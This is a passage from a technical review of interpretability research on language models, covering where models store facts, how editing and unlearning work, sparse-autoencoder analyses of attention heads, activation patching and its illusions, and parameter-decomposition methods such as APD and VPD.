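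To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations and chose the MLP blocks where accuracy rose sharply. CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories, so probes wouldn't work there. Instead, they used path patching to find the components that act directly on the logits, and then the MLP blocks that act through those components. They fine-tuned the chosen parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, keeping the number of trainable parameters the same whether they chose the parts by finding the lookup stage, by causal tracing or at random.

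The clearest results came from editing models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sport. The researchers trained the edits on sentence completions and tested them with multiple-choice questions. Only the lookup edits carried over well, giving the new answers with more than 40% higher accuracy than the other edits. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

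In the models edited with causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. That evidence is somewhat circular, since the researchers had also used probes to choose the lookup layers, but the multiple-choice and retraining tests don't have this problem. The advantage also depended on the task, since most choices of components did about equally well when the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf.

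Guo and colleagues say their findings qualify those of Hase and colleagues, though the two largely agree about causal tracing. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, edits guided by tracing were often no better than edits to the whole model. Edits guided by locating an intermediate step in the computation did help, because they made the old fact harder to bring back in tests.

Neither study could check whether its locations were correct, because nobody knows exactly where an ordinary model stores a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by training models with known storage sites. They divided 1,200 fictional people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which made up most of the model. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all the weights. They trained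 models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters this way, then tried to make each model forget personal details from three of the groups.

To measure how precisely a method targeted the right weights, the researchers scored how each weight had changed. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the storage sites scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method, SimNPO, reached only 0.515. Yet judged by the model's answers, it removed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that could change only the weights at the storage sites. Because of that restriction, the oracle's precision was high by design, at 0.915.

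The difference appeared when the researchers tried to recover the email addresses. They trained the models to answer questions about other people, then asked them 200 times about each of 100 people the models should have forgotten. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted just as well as the oracle for phone numbers and driving licences. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so location may not explain the whole difference. Boglioni and colleagues concede that ordinary models may not store knowledge in such well-defined places.

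### Readable, causal and editable

A survey posted as a preprint in August 2026 argues that much of the disagreement comes from using "localised" in three senses:

| Sense | What it means for a set of components | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A researcher can read the information from them | Train a probe on their activations |
| Causal | The behaviour changes when a researcher intervenes on them | Ablation, patching or causal tracing |
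| Editable | A change to their weights changes the knowledge and leaves other knowledge intact | ROME or restricted fine-tuning |

According to the survey, no study has rigorously measured all three together. Researchers have compared the causal and editable senses most directly, especially Hase and colleagues. The survey also cites a 2025 unlearning study by Lee and colleagues, in which confining updates to the region known to hold the knowledge did not always improve the balance between forgetting and retention. This result contrasts with the oracle's success with email addresses.

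Fewer studies directly compare the representational and causal senses. The survey's main example is work by Sharma and Le, which found that demographic information was easiest to read in a model's early layers but influenced its behaviour mostly in later ones.

The representational and editable senses are the least studied pair. The survey excludes Wang and Veitch's experiment from the editable category because it classes their edits as changes to activations. That seems too strict, since their optimised edit is mathematically equivalent to a small change in a layer's output matrix. If the experiment counts, its result differs from that of Guo and colleagues, who found that probes were a good guide to where to edit an athlete's sport. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, probes were a poor guide to which heads could be edited to make answers more truthful.

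The way the researchers used the probes may explain part of this. Inference-time intervention selects the heads where probes are most accurate, but high accuracy shows only that the information is present in those heads. Guo and colleagues looked for the layers where accuracy rose, and a rise is better evidence that a layer adds the information.

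## Separating a component's functions by what it writes and where it sends it

Ablating or editing a whole attention head affects everything the head does. To explain or change only one of its behaviours, researchers can leave the head intact and attribute the behaviour to part of its activity. They have divided that activity by the features a component writes, the routes into and out of it, directions within it, and how strongly it is active. All these methods produce pieces even if the component has only one function, so researchers also need evidence that the model itself uses the pieces.

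### Features that each head writes

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked mainly on GPT-2 Small. In each layer of this model, 12 heads each collect a vector of 64 numbers from the tokens they attend to. The researchers joined these vectors end to end into one vector $z$ of 768 numbers and trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite it as

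$$z = \sum_i f_i(z)\,d_i + b + \varepsilon(z).$$

Here $d_i$ is the unit direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(z)$ is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any one token. The term $b$ is the same for every text, and $\varepsilon(z)$ is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

Since $z$ consists of 12 slices, one per head, so does every feature direction. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice that belongs to head $k$, that head's share of feature $i$ is

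$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

For example, if two slices have lengths 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest are zero, the two heads get 57% and 43% of the feature. Training a separate autoencoder on each head would have missed features that span several heads.

For each of the model's 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the largest shares and read the texts that activated them. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. They therefore estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

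The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Kissane and colleagues concede that they may have missed a pattern connecting a head's features, or that an autoencoder may have learned misleading features. The ranking also ignores how much each feature affects the model's output, so a head could seem to have several functions because of features that barely affect it. The 14 exceptions are only candidates for heads with a single function, because ten related features can't show that a head does nothing else.

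Some of head 10.2's autoencoder features raised the score of a digit from earlier in the text, such as the "8" in "Image 5/8" after "Image 2/8". Others raised the score of the random-looking characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/". The researchers tested both tasks without the autoencoder by writing artificial prompts for each and ablating every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 increased the loss most on both tasks. This head is also a backup name mover in the John-and-Mary circuit, so copying digits and copying names may be one operation. Completing a web address is harder to describe as copying, because the characters need not have appeared before.

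Dividing heads by feature can also distinguish heads that seem redundant. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but many of head 5.1's features were active only when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text. To test this difference, Kissane and colleagues generated random repeated sequences and measured each head's attention to the token that induction would predict. Head 5.1's average attention rose from less than 0.3 when one token matched to more than 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5.5's average was already about 0.7 when one token matched.

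They then took real text with a long match and replaced one token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. An ablation experiment that used only long matches could make the two heads look interchangeable.

The autoencoders also helped to explain the position signal in the John-and-Mary circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found but not identified. Three features in layer 5 affected the logit difference, and they seemed to record whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts:

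| Change to the prompt that supplied the outputs | Logit difference preserved |
|---|---|
| New names, filler text at the start and filler text between the two "Johns", but the same order around "and" | 93% |
| Only "and" changed to "alongside" | 43% |

The percentages are relative to setting these outputs to zero. If the signal had recorded a name's position in the sentence, the filler text should have done more damage than the one-word change.

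### Whether learned features belong to the model

The hypotheses about heads 10.2, 5.1 and 5.5 and the position signal came from the autoencoder, and other experiments then tested them. But the count of 14 single-purpose heads depends entirely on the dictionary of features, so the dictionary's weaknesses also affect the count.

One weakness is the error term, the part of the attention output that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which could contain a function that no feature represents. Kissane and colleagues replaced each layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the model's loss, on a scale where 0% is the loss with the output set to zero and 100% is the loss of the intact model. The 12 layers of GPT-2 Small scored between 76% and 99%, and a layer of the larger Gemma-2B scored 75%. Zeroing a layer's output can raise the loss a lot, so the error may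 be sizeable even when the score is high. If zeroing raised the loss from 3.0 to 4.0, a score of 80% would mean a loss of 3.2.

The features also depend on the researcher's choices. A small dictionary tends to contain general features and a larger one more specific features, which could change the count of single-purpose heads. If a larger dictionary replaced "copy a digit" with ten features, one for each digit, they could fill all ten places in a head's ranking and make the head seem to have only one function. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also lists earlier findings that features vary with the random starting point of training.

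Their own experiments tested whether the usual evaluations can detect a bad dictionary. One used artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. So an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well with the wrong features. The artificial task may be harder than the real one in one respect, because 20 active features is a lot for 100 dimensions.

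They then trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with versions that had partly random components:

- A frozen decoder kept the feature directions at random values.
- A soft-frozen decoder let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting value stayed at 0.8 or higher.
- A frozen encoder kept the weights that determine when each feature is active at random values, apart from a learned threshold.

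These are the headline scores:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Another language model can predict from a feature's description which texts activate it | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| A single feature can identify a known concept, such as positive sentiment | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing features alters one fact about a subject and leaves others intact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

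The closest matches came mostly from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but such a turn can raise a direction's similarity to a chosen target to 0.6 or more. These directions could therefore reflect a great deal of learning.

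The fully frozen decoder is a stricter comparison. It matched a trained autoencoder at identifying known concepts, with both scoring 0.70 in one setting, so a good score on that test is weak evidence of learned features. But it explained only 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained autoencoder, and scored 0.57–0.62 at changing single facts, compared with 0.72–0.74. Those two tests distinguish trained directions from random ones, though by less than one might expect. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

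Even a feature that does belong to the model may have several meanings. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues collected 1,000 texts that strongly activated a neuron or an autoencoder feature, sorted them into five clusters, and had a language model describe each cluster. To test a description, they generated new texts that fitted it and calculated the probability that such a text would activate the neuron or feature more than a random text would, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average for neurons in GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. For autoencoder features, it scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in a Gemma model. They conclude that neurons gave more reliable interpretations than autoencoder features, but the neurons and features came from different models, which could account for some of the gap.

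To show that a feature is the model's own, researchers would need to find it again with other starting points and dictionary sizes, and show that it predicts the effects of interventions better than a feature from a frozen baseline does. Specificity alone wouldn't be enough, because Li and Subramani found circuits of neurons to be about as specific as circuits of features.

### Routes out of a component

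A head can also have different functions because different later components use its output. In repeated text, for example, an induction head can directly raise the logit of the next token, but in the John-and-Mary circuit it works through the S-inhibition heads. Ablating the head removes both effects, while path patching can block only one of the routes.

Suppose an early head matters to two tasks, and its output reaches two later heads, P and Q:

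| Route blocked | Logits lost on task 1 | Logits lost on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Early head to P | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Early head to Q | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Both | 2.1 | 2.1 |

This is a double dissociation between two connections of the same head. It would justify assigning task 1 to the connection with P and task 2 to the connection with Q, even if the early head writes the same vector in both tasks.

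Searching every connection between components takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. The later head can use the earlier one's output in its queries, keys or values, which makes 28,512 possible connections before counting the MLP blocks. Kissane and colleagues reduced the computation by holding attention patterns and normalisation scales at their observed values. Each feature's activation, before the final ReLU, is then a sum of contributions from earlier components, which researchers can trace back one layer at a time. Their tool follows only routes between attention layers, because an MLP block does not pass on its inputs as a simple sum. It also can't show how the attention patterns arose, since it treats them as given.

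Separating a head's functions by route fails if two functions use the same route. The names and colours tasks share most of their heads in GPT-2 Medium, and probably many of the connections between those heads. To show that two routes have separate functions, a researcher has to block each one and measure both behaviours, because a list of the strongest connections for each task doesn't show what else those connections do.

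### Routes into a neuron

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, divide a neuron by the components that activate it. They studied image-recognition networks and assumed that each meaning of a neuron has its own circuit in the layers below. For one neuron $k$, the method has four steps:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, estimate how much every neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to that activation.
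3. Sort the 100 lists of contributions into clusters, usually two.
4. Treat each cluster as a "virtual neuron", and assign any new image to the nearest cluster.

The estimate in step 2 is the lower neuron's activation multiplied by its influence on the upper one:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}.$$

One neuron responded to both hairy dogs and mazes. Different lower-layer neurons activated it in each case, so the method could separate the two responses. The method also separated another neuron's responses to lipsticks and boars.

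Clustering the contributions worked better than the earlier approach of clustering the layer's activations. Activations reflect everything in an image, including things irrelevant to the neuron. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its images also contained boats or aeroplanes, which made their activations differ even when the neuron was responding to similar things. Dreyer and colleagues compared the two methods using a separate image model, CLIP, which placed the image patches within each contribution-based cluster closer together. They did not ask people to judge the clusters.

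A clustering method set to find two clusters will find two, even for a neuron with one meaning. Dreyer and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the clusters were, and for some neurons, such as one for coral-like structures, they weren't clearly separate. Even a clear separation shows only a difference in what activates the neuron. Both virtual neurons have the same outgoing weights, so later layers get the same signal from the neuron for a dog and a maze if the activations are equal. To show that the virtual neurons serve separate functions in the network, researchers would have to remove the contributions behind one of them and check that only the matching behaviour is impaired.

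### Directions within a head

A head's value and output matrices together form a matrix $W$ that turns what the head reads from the residual stream into what it writes. In GPT-2 Small, $W$ has 768 rows and columns, but because a head works with only 64 numbers internally, singular value decomposition can divide it into just 64 pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\;u_i \otimes v_i.$$

Each piece reads the stream along one direction, $u_i$, and writes a vector along another, $v_i$. The piece's strength is $s_i$. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions.

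Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used these pieces to find connections between heads without running the model. They calculated a composition score,

$$\text{CS}(W_1,W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert},$$

which is high when an earlier matrix $W_1$ writes in directions that a later matrix $W_2$ reads. For whole heads, the score was too noisy to be useful. Heads known to work together in the John-and-Mary circuit didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. For single pieces, the result was much clearer. One piece of S-inhibition head 8.6 had a score with name mover 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for the pieces of that head. The duplicate token head 3.0 connected to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two of its pieces. But the researchers found no such channel between previous token heads and induction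 heads.

Removing the highest-scoring piece from an S-inhibition head generally reduced the name mover's preference for attending to "Mary" by 7–14%, although head 7.3 was an exception. Replacing the whole output of head 8.10 with a large multiple of the vector that one piece writes turned the name mover away from either the first or the second name, depending on the multiple's sign, whatever the names were.

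The same pieces also affected a task without people's names. The model read a list of objects, then a shuffled list with one missing, and had to name the missing object. The researchers set three pieces from the S-inhibition heads according to the answer's position in the list, which raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model scored with four. They needed to know the answer's position to do this, so the improvement doesn't measure what the model can do alone. But it suggests that these pieces perform one general operation, marking which list positions to avoid, and that the names task is one use of it.

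Singular value decomposition doesn't always separate functions, however. Suppose a head has two equally strong functions. One reads direction $a_1$ and writes $b_1$, and the other reads $a_2$ and writes $b_2$, where all four vectors have length 1. The reading directions are at right angles, but the writing directions overlap, with $b_1\cdot b_2 = c$. The decomposition then finds pieces that read

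$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt2},$$

with strengths $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$. Each piece is an equal mixture of the two functions, however small the overlap. The mixing is weaker if one function is much stronger than the other. A piece therefore needs support from experiments, such as those on the S-inhibition heads, before a researcher can treat it as a function of the head.

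### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Researchers can also search for a direction by experiment, patching only the part of an activation that lies along it. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$z_B^{\text{patched}} = z_B + (v\cdot z_A - v\cdot z_B)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can change the model's answer to the one for prompt A even when the model does not use $v$ to represent the difference between the prompts.

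Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries $x$ from the input to the output.

Now suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the activation for an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes

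$$2\times2 + 1 = 5.$$

The network behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, although the patch did not change the third unit. The first unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the patch transferred half of that difference to the second unit, which the network does not normally use.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used gradient descent to search for directions that, when patched, would reverse the position of the names in the John-and-Mary task. One search covered the neurons of the MLP block in layer 8, which seemed to contribute little to the circuit. The other covered the residual stream just after that layer. A reduction in the logit difference of more than 100% means that the model favoured the wrong name on average:

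| Patched activations | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that later components can't read. An MLP block in this model has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activity have no effect on what it writes. Removing the disconnected part from the MLP direction eliminated most of the patch's effect, although that part has no effect when patched alone. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal,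 as expected if the model uses it.

This may also help explain why ROME can insert facts at layers where tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP block is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the block stores the original fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. The test could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the patches.

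The three-unit network shows why the definition is open to dispute. Which units count as disconnected, dormant or in use depends on the researcher's choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues point out that, after a suitable rotation, the direction they call illusory becomes the one that carries the number. They accept that the distinction is artificial in this example, but argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. Alternatively, the MLP block might contain two directions that both represent the names' positions but normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would need such a pair.

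Patching one direction within the MLP block removed almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole block did not move the model towards the wrong name. So a successful patch along a direction is not enough to show that the model normally uses that direction. The patch should also work without the direction's disconnected part, and removing what the component normally writes in that direction should harm the behaviour.

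Merullo and colleagues addressed the objection by patching the pieces of the S-inhibition heads. This reduced the logit difference by 97.5% and made the model predict the wrong name in 35% of cases. An effect this large is encouraging, but it can't rule out a dormant pathway. Their removal experiment is better evidence, because removing a pathway that was already inactive should make little difference. They also chose the pieces from the weights rather than by searching for a patch that changed the answer, which makes an accidental combination of unrelated directions less likely.

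### Strength of activation

A component might also represent different things at different strengths. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that a neuron's values on texts about one topic, such as business, form a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with a centre that differs between topics. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of a layer's output, so its finding is about what this report calls dimensions of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

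For each topic, the researchers calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's values and assigned the topic the range

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma],$$

which contains about 99% of a bell curve. To erase the topic, they set the neuron to zero only when its value fell within this range. They compared this with setting the same neurons to zero on every text. In GPT-2 they masked half of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, and in Llama-3.2-3B they masked 30%. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

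| Model and texts | Target topic, whole neurons | Target topic, ranges | Other topics, whole neurons | Other topics, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia entries | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia entries | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Masking by range erased the target topic almost as well as masking whole neurons, and did less damage to other topics and to the model in general. When news topics were erased from Llama, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with whole neurons and to 8.0 with ranges. But masking by range still had severe side effects in Llama.

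Overlap between the ranges probably causes some of this damage. If two topics have the same standard deviation, their ranges don't overlap only when their means are more than five standard deviations apart. If the means are two standard deviations apart, each topic's range would contain 69% of the other's values, and if they are three apart, it would contain 31%.

The comparison also favours ranges by design. A range contains nearly all of the target topic's values, so masking it should harm that topic about as much as masking the whole neuron. For other topics, masking only the range can only leave more values untouched. Ranges were therefore likely to show some advantage even if the model makes no special use of them.

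The ranges are the model's own units only if later components respond differently to each range, rather than just more strongly to higher values. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found the ranges by sorting texts by topic, which doesn't show how later components use them. Researchers could test this by moving a neuron's value from the range for business into the range for science, while leaving the text and all other neurons unchanged. If the model uses the ranges, its answer should shift towards science, and an equally large change that stays outside the science range should not have the same effect. A single neuron may have too little influence to produce a visible shift, so the test would probably need to move many at once.

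## Separating functions in the weights

Activations show what a component did on one input, but the weights that produced that behaviour are used on every input. If an autoencoder feature is active when a head copies a digit, a researcher still doesn't know which weights the head used to copy it, or whether it also uses them to copy names. Some researchers therefore try to separate the functions in the weights themselves.

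Singular value decomposition does this, but it can mix functions, as it did for the head with two equally strong functions. That head's matrix is

$$W = a_1\otimes b_1 + a_2\otimes b_2,$$

where the first function reads direction $a_1$ and writes $b_1$, and the second reads $a_2$ and writes $b_2$.

We can judge which division is better by how few pieces the model needs on each text. Suppose a text contains $a_1$ but not $a_2$. If each function has its own piece, the model needs only the first piece, and removing the second changes nothing. If each piece mixes the two functions, both pieces respond and the model needs both. On average, the division by function requires fewer pieces per text.

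Parameter decomposition extends this idea to a whole network. It expresses the weights as a sum of pieces, and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. A piece can include weights from several heads or layers, and a single head can contain parts of several pieces.

### Faithful, minimal and simple pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and looks for pieces $P_1, \ldots, P_C$ that meet three requirements:

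- Faithfulness: the pieces add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on any one input, a few pieces are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each piece involves few layers and has a low rank, which is the number of reading and writing pairs that a matrix requires.

Splitting a network's weights into pieces requires simplicity, minimality and faithfulness together to rule out useless answers. Without simplicity, a single piece containing the whole network would be acceptable. Without minimality, a separate piece for every weight would be acceptable. Without faithfulness, the pieces could reproduce the network's behaviour using weights that the network doesn't have.

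Each requirement has its own loss term:

$$L_{\text{faithful}} = \text{MSE}\Big(\theta^*,\ \sum_c P_c\Big),$$

$$L_{\text{minimal}} = D\big(f(x;\theta^*),\ f(x;\kappa(x))\big),$$

$$L_{\text{simple}} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p, \qquad 0<p<1.$$

MSE is the mean squared error, $f(x;\theta)$ is the output on input $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The vector $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the pieces that seem to matter most on $x$. The numbers $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of piece $c$ in layer $l$, one for each reading and writing pair. An exponent $p$ below 1 favours a few strong pairs over many weak ones. With $p=\tfrac12$, one pair of strength 4 adds 2 to the penalty, while four pairs of strength 1 add 4.

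Training repeats two steps:

1. Run the original network and use gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output.
2. Add up the pieces with the $k$ highest estimates, run the network with only those weights, and adjust the pieces to bring its output closer to the original.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct division they already knew. The first kind was the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues. In the triangle example, the columns of the weight matrix are the three feature directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, and the natural pieces are three matrices that each keep one column. When only feature 1 is present, the first piece alone gives the same output as the full network. Singular value decomposition cannot find all three pieces, because a matrix with two rows has at most two singular pieces.

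Braun and colleagues recovered the feature directions almost exactly in networks with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99 in both, but the learned columns had only about 89% and 94% of the correct length, respectively.

A second network had to compute 100 functions, $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 different inputs, with only 50 neurons. APD found a piece for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. When the researchers removed half of the pieces at random, the output barely changed if they spared the pieces for the active inputs, but got much worse if they didn't. Some pieces also carried part of a second function. When the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, APD still found single pieces that used neurons in both layers, but it made more errors.

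### Testing necessity by removal

In APD, every piece is as large as the whole network, the researcher has to guess $k$ in advance, and gradients often estimate a piece's importance poorly. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) changed the method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* to avoid all three practical problems.

One way to separate functions is to split each weight matrix into pieces that each have one reading direction and one writing direction. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a piece takes 1,536 numbers to store, compared with 589,824 for a full matrix. A matrix can have more pieces than its rank, which superposition may require. The disadvantage is that a function spread over several matrices consists of several pieces, which researchers have to group afterwards.

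Instead of choosing $k$, they train small additional networks to predict each piece's importance $g$ on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, they multiply the piece by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact. A piece with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear, and the output should be the same in every case. A penalty on $g$ pushes all importances towards 0, so a piece should keep a high value only if weakening it would change the output.

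Weakening pieces independently also exposes cancellation. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a token's logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, just as Wang's writers and cancellers together seemed to contribute nothing, but removing only one shifts it by 3, so the method has to treat both as important. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the method recovered the known functions in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones that APD could hardly decompose.

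Random removal turned out to be too weak a test for language models. In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, who report that removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces did enormous damage, but that random sampling rarely found these combinations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also uses gradients to search for the most damaging combinations, and trains the pieces to withstand these removals.

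VPD also penalises pieces that the model needs often. Even a piece with one reading direction can serve two unrelated functions, one when its activation is strongly positive and the other when it is strongly negative. If the model needs a piece at $n$ tokens in a batch, the extra penalty is proportional to

$$n\log_2(1+n).$$

The penalty is 25.4 for one piece that the model needs at 8 tokens, but 18.6 in total for two pieces that it needs at 4 tokens each. Splitting a piece therefore lowers the penalty if its two functions occur at different tokens.

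### Results in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they had trained. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, but left out the embedding and unembedding matrices. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of these at any one token, or about nine per matrix.

To check how much of the model's behaviour these pieces reproduce, the researchers measured its loss with different pieces in place. The last column shows how much of the original training the model had completed when it first reached the same loss:

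| Weights in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces intact, others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

A rise from 2.71 to 2.94 is worse than it looks, because the model had already reached 2.94 after an eighth of its training. The pieces that VPD counts as unimportant therefore contain much of what the model learned later.

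Deliberately searching for a harmful combination of unimportant pieces does more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 10.8, so the 160-step search made the predictions worse than uniform guessing.

Complete resistance may be too strict a requirement, however. Suppose 50 unimportant pieces each add 0.1 to a logit and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Their effects cancel, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones raises the logit by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count such noise as part of the computation, so their evaluation made the adversary use the same combination of removals on all 128 texts in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise specific to one text. They have not settled how much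 resistance is enough.

### Dividing an attention head

VPD's pieces also divide attention. A head's attention score between two tokens is a sum over pairs of query and key pieces:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,d} q_c\; s_{cd}(\tau)\; k_d .$$

Here $q_c$ is how strongly the current token activates query piece $c$, and $k_d$ is how strongly the other token activates key piece $d$. The head's weights determine $s_{cd}(\tau)$, the strength of the interaction when the tokens are $\tau$ positions apart.

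Head 1.1 in this model would usually be called a previous token head, but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. Much of this attention comes from query piece 316 and key piece 329, which are necessary at almost every token and interact most strongly at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query piece 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the layer's heads that normally attended to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

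Query piece 316 also interacts with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the boundaries between parts of a text. In head 1.4, it directs attention many tokens back, and in heads 1.0 and 1.5, a few tokens back. In head 1.1, the pair seems to make boundary tokens attend more to themselves.

Head 1.1 therefore has at least two functions that share a query piece but use different key pieces. Other heads also perform both functions, so ablating head 1.1 would damage only part of each. The evidence for the boundary function is weaker because it comes from the pair's contribution to attention scores, not from an ablation. Removing query piece 316 can't separate the two functions because both depend on it, so a researcher would have to remove key pieces 329 and 119 separately and measure both kinds of attention each time.

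### Explaining and editing a prediction

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that could produce this answer and found six. Four of them carry the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

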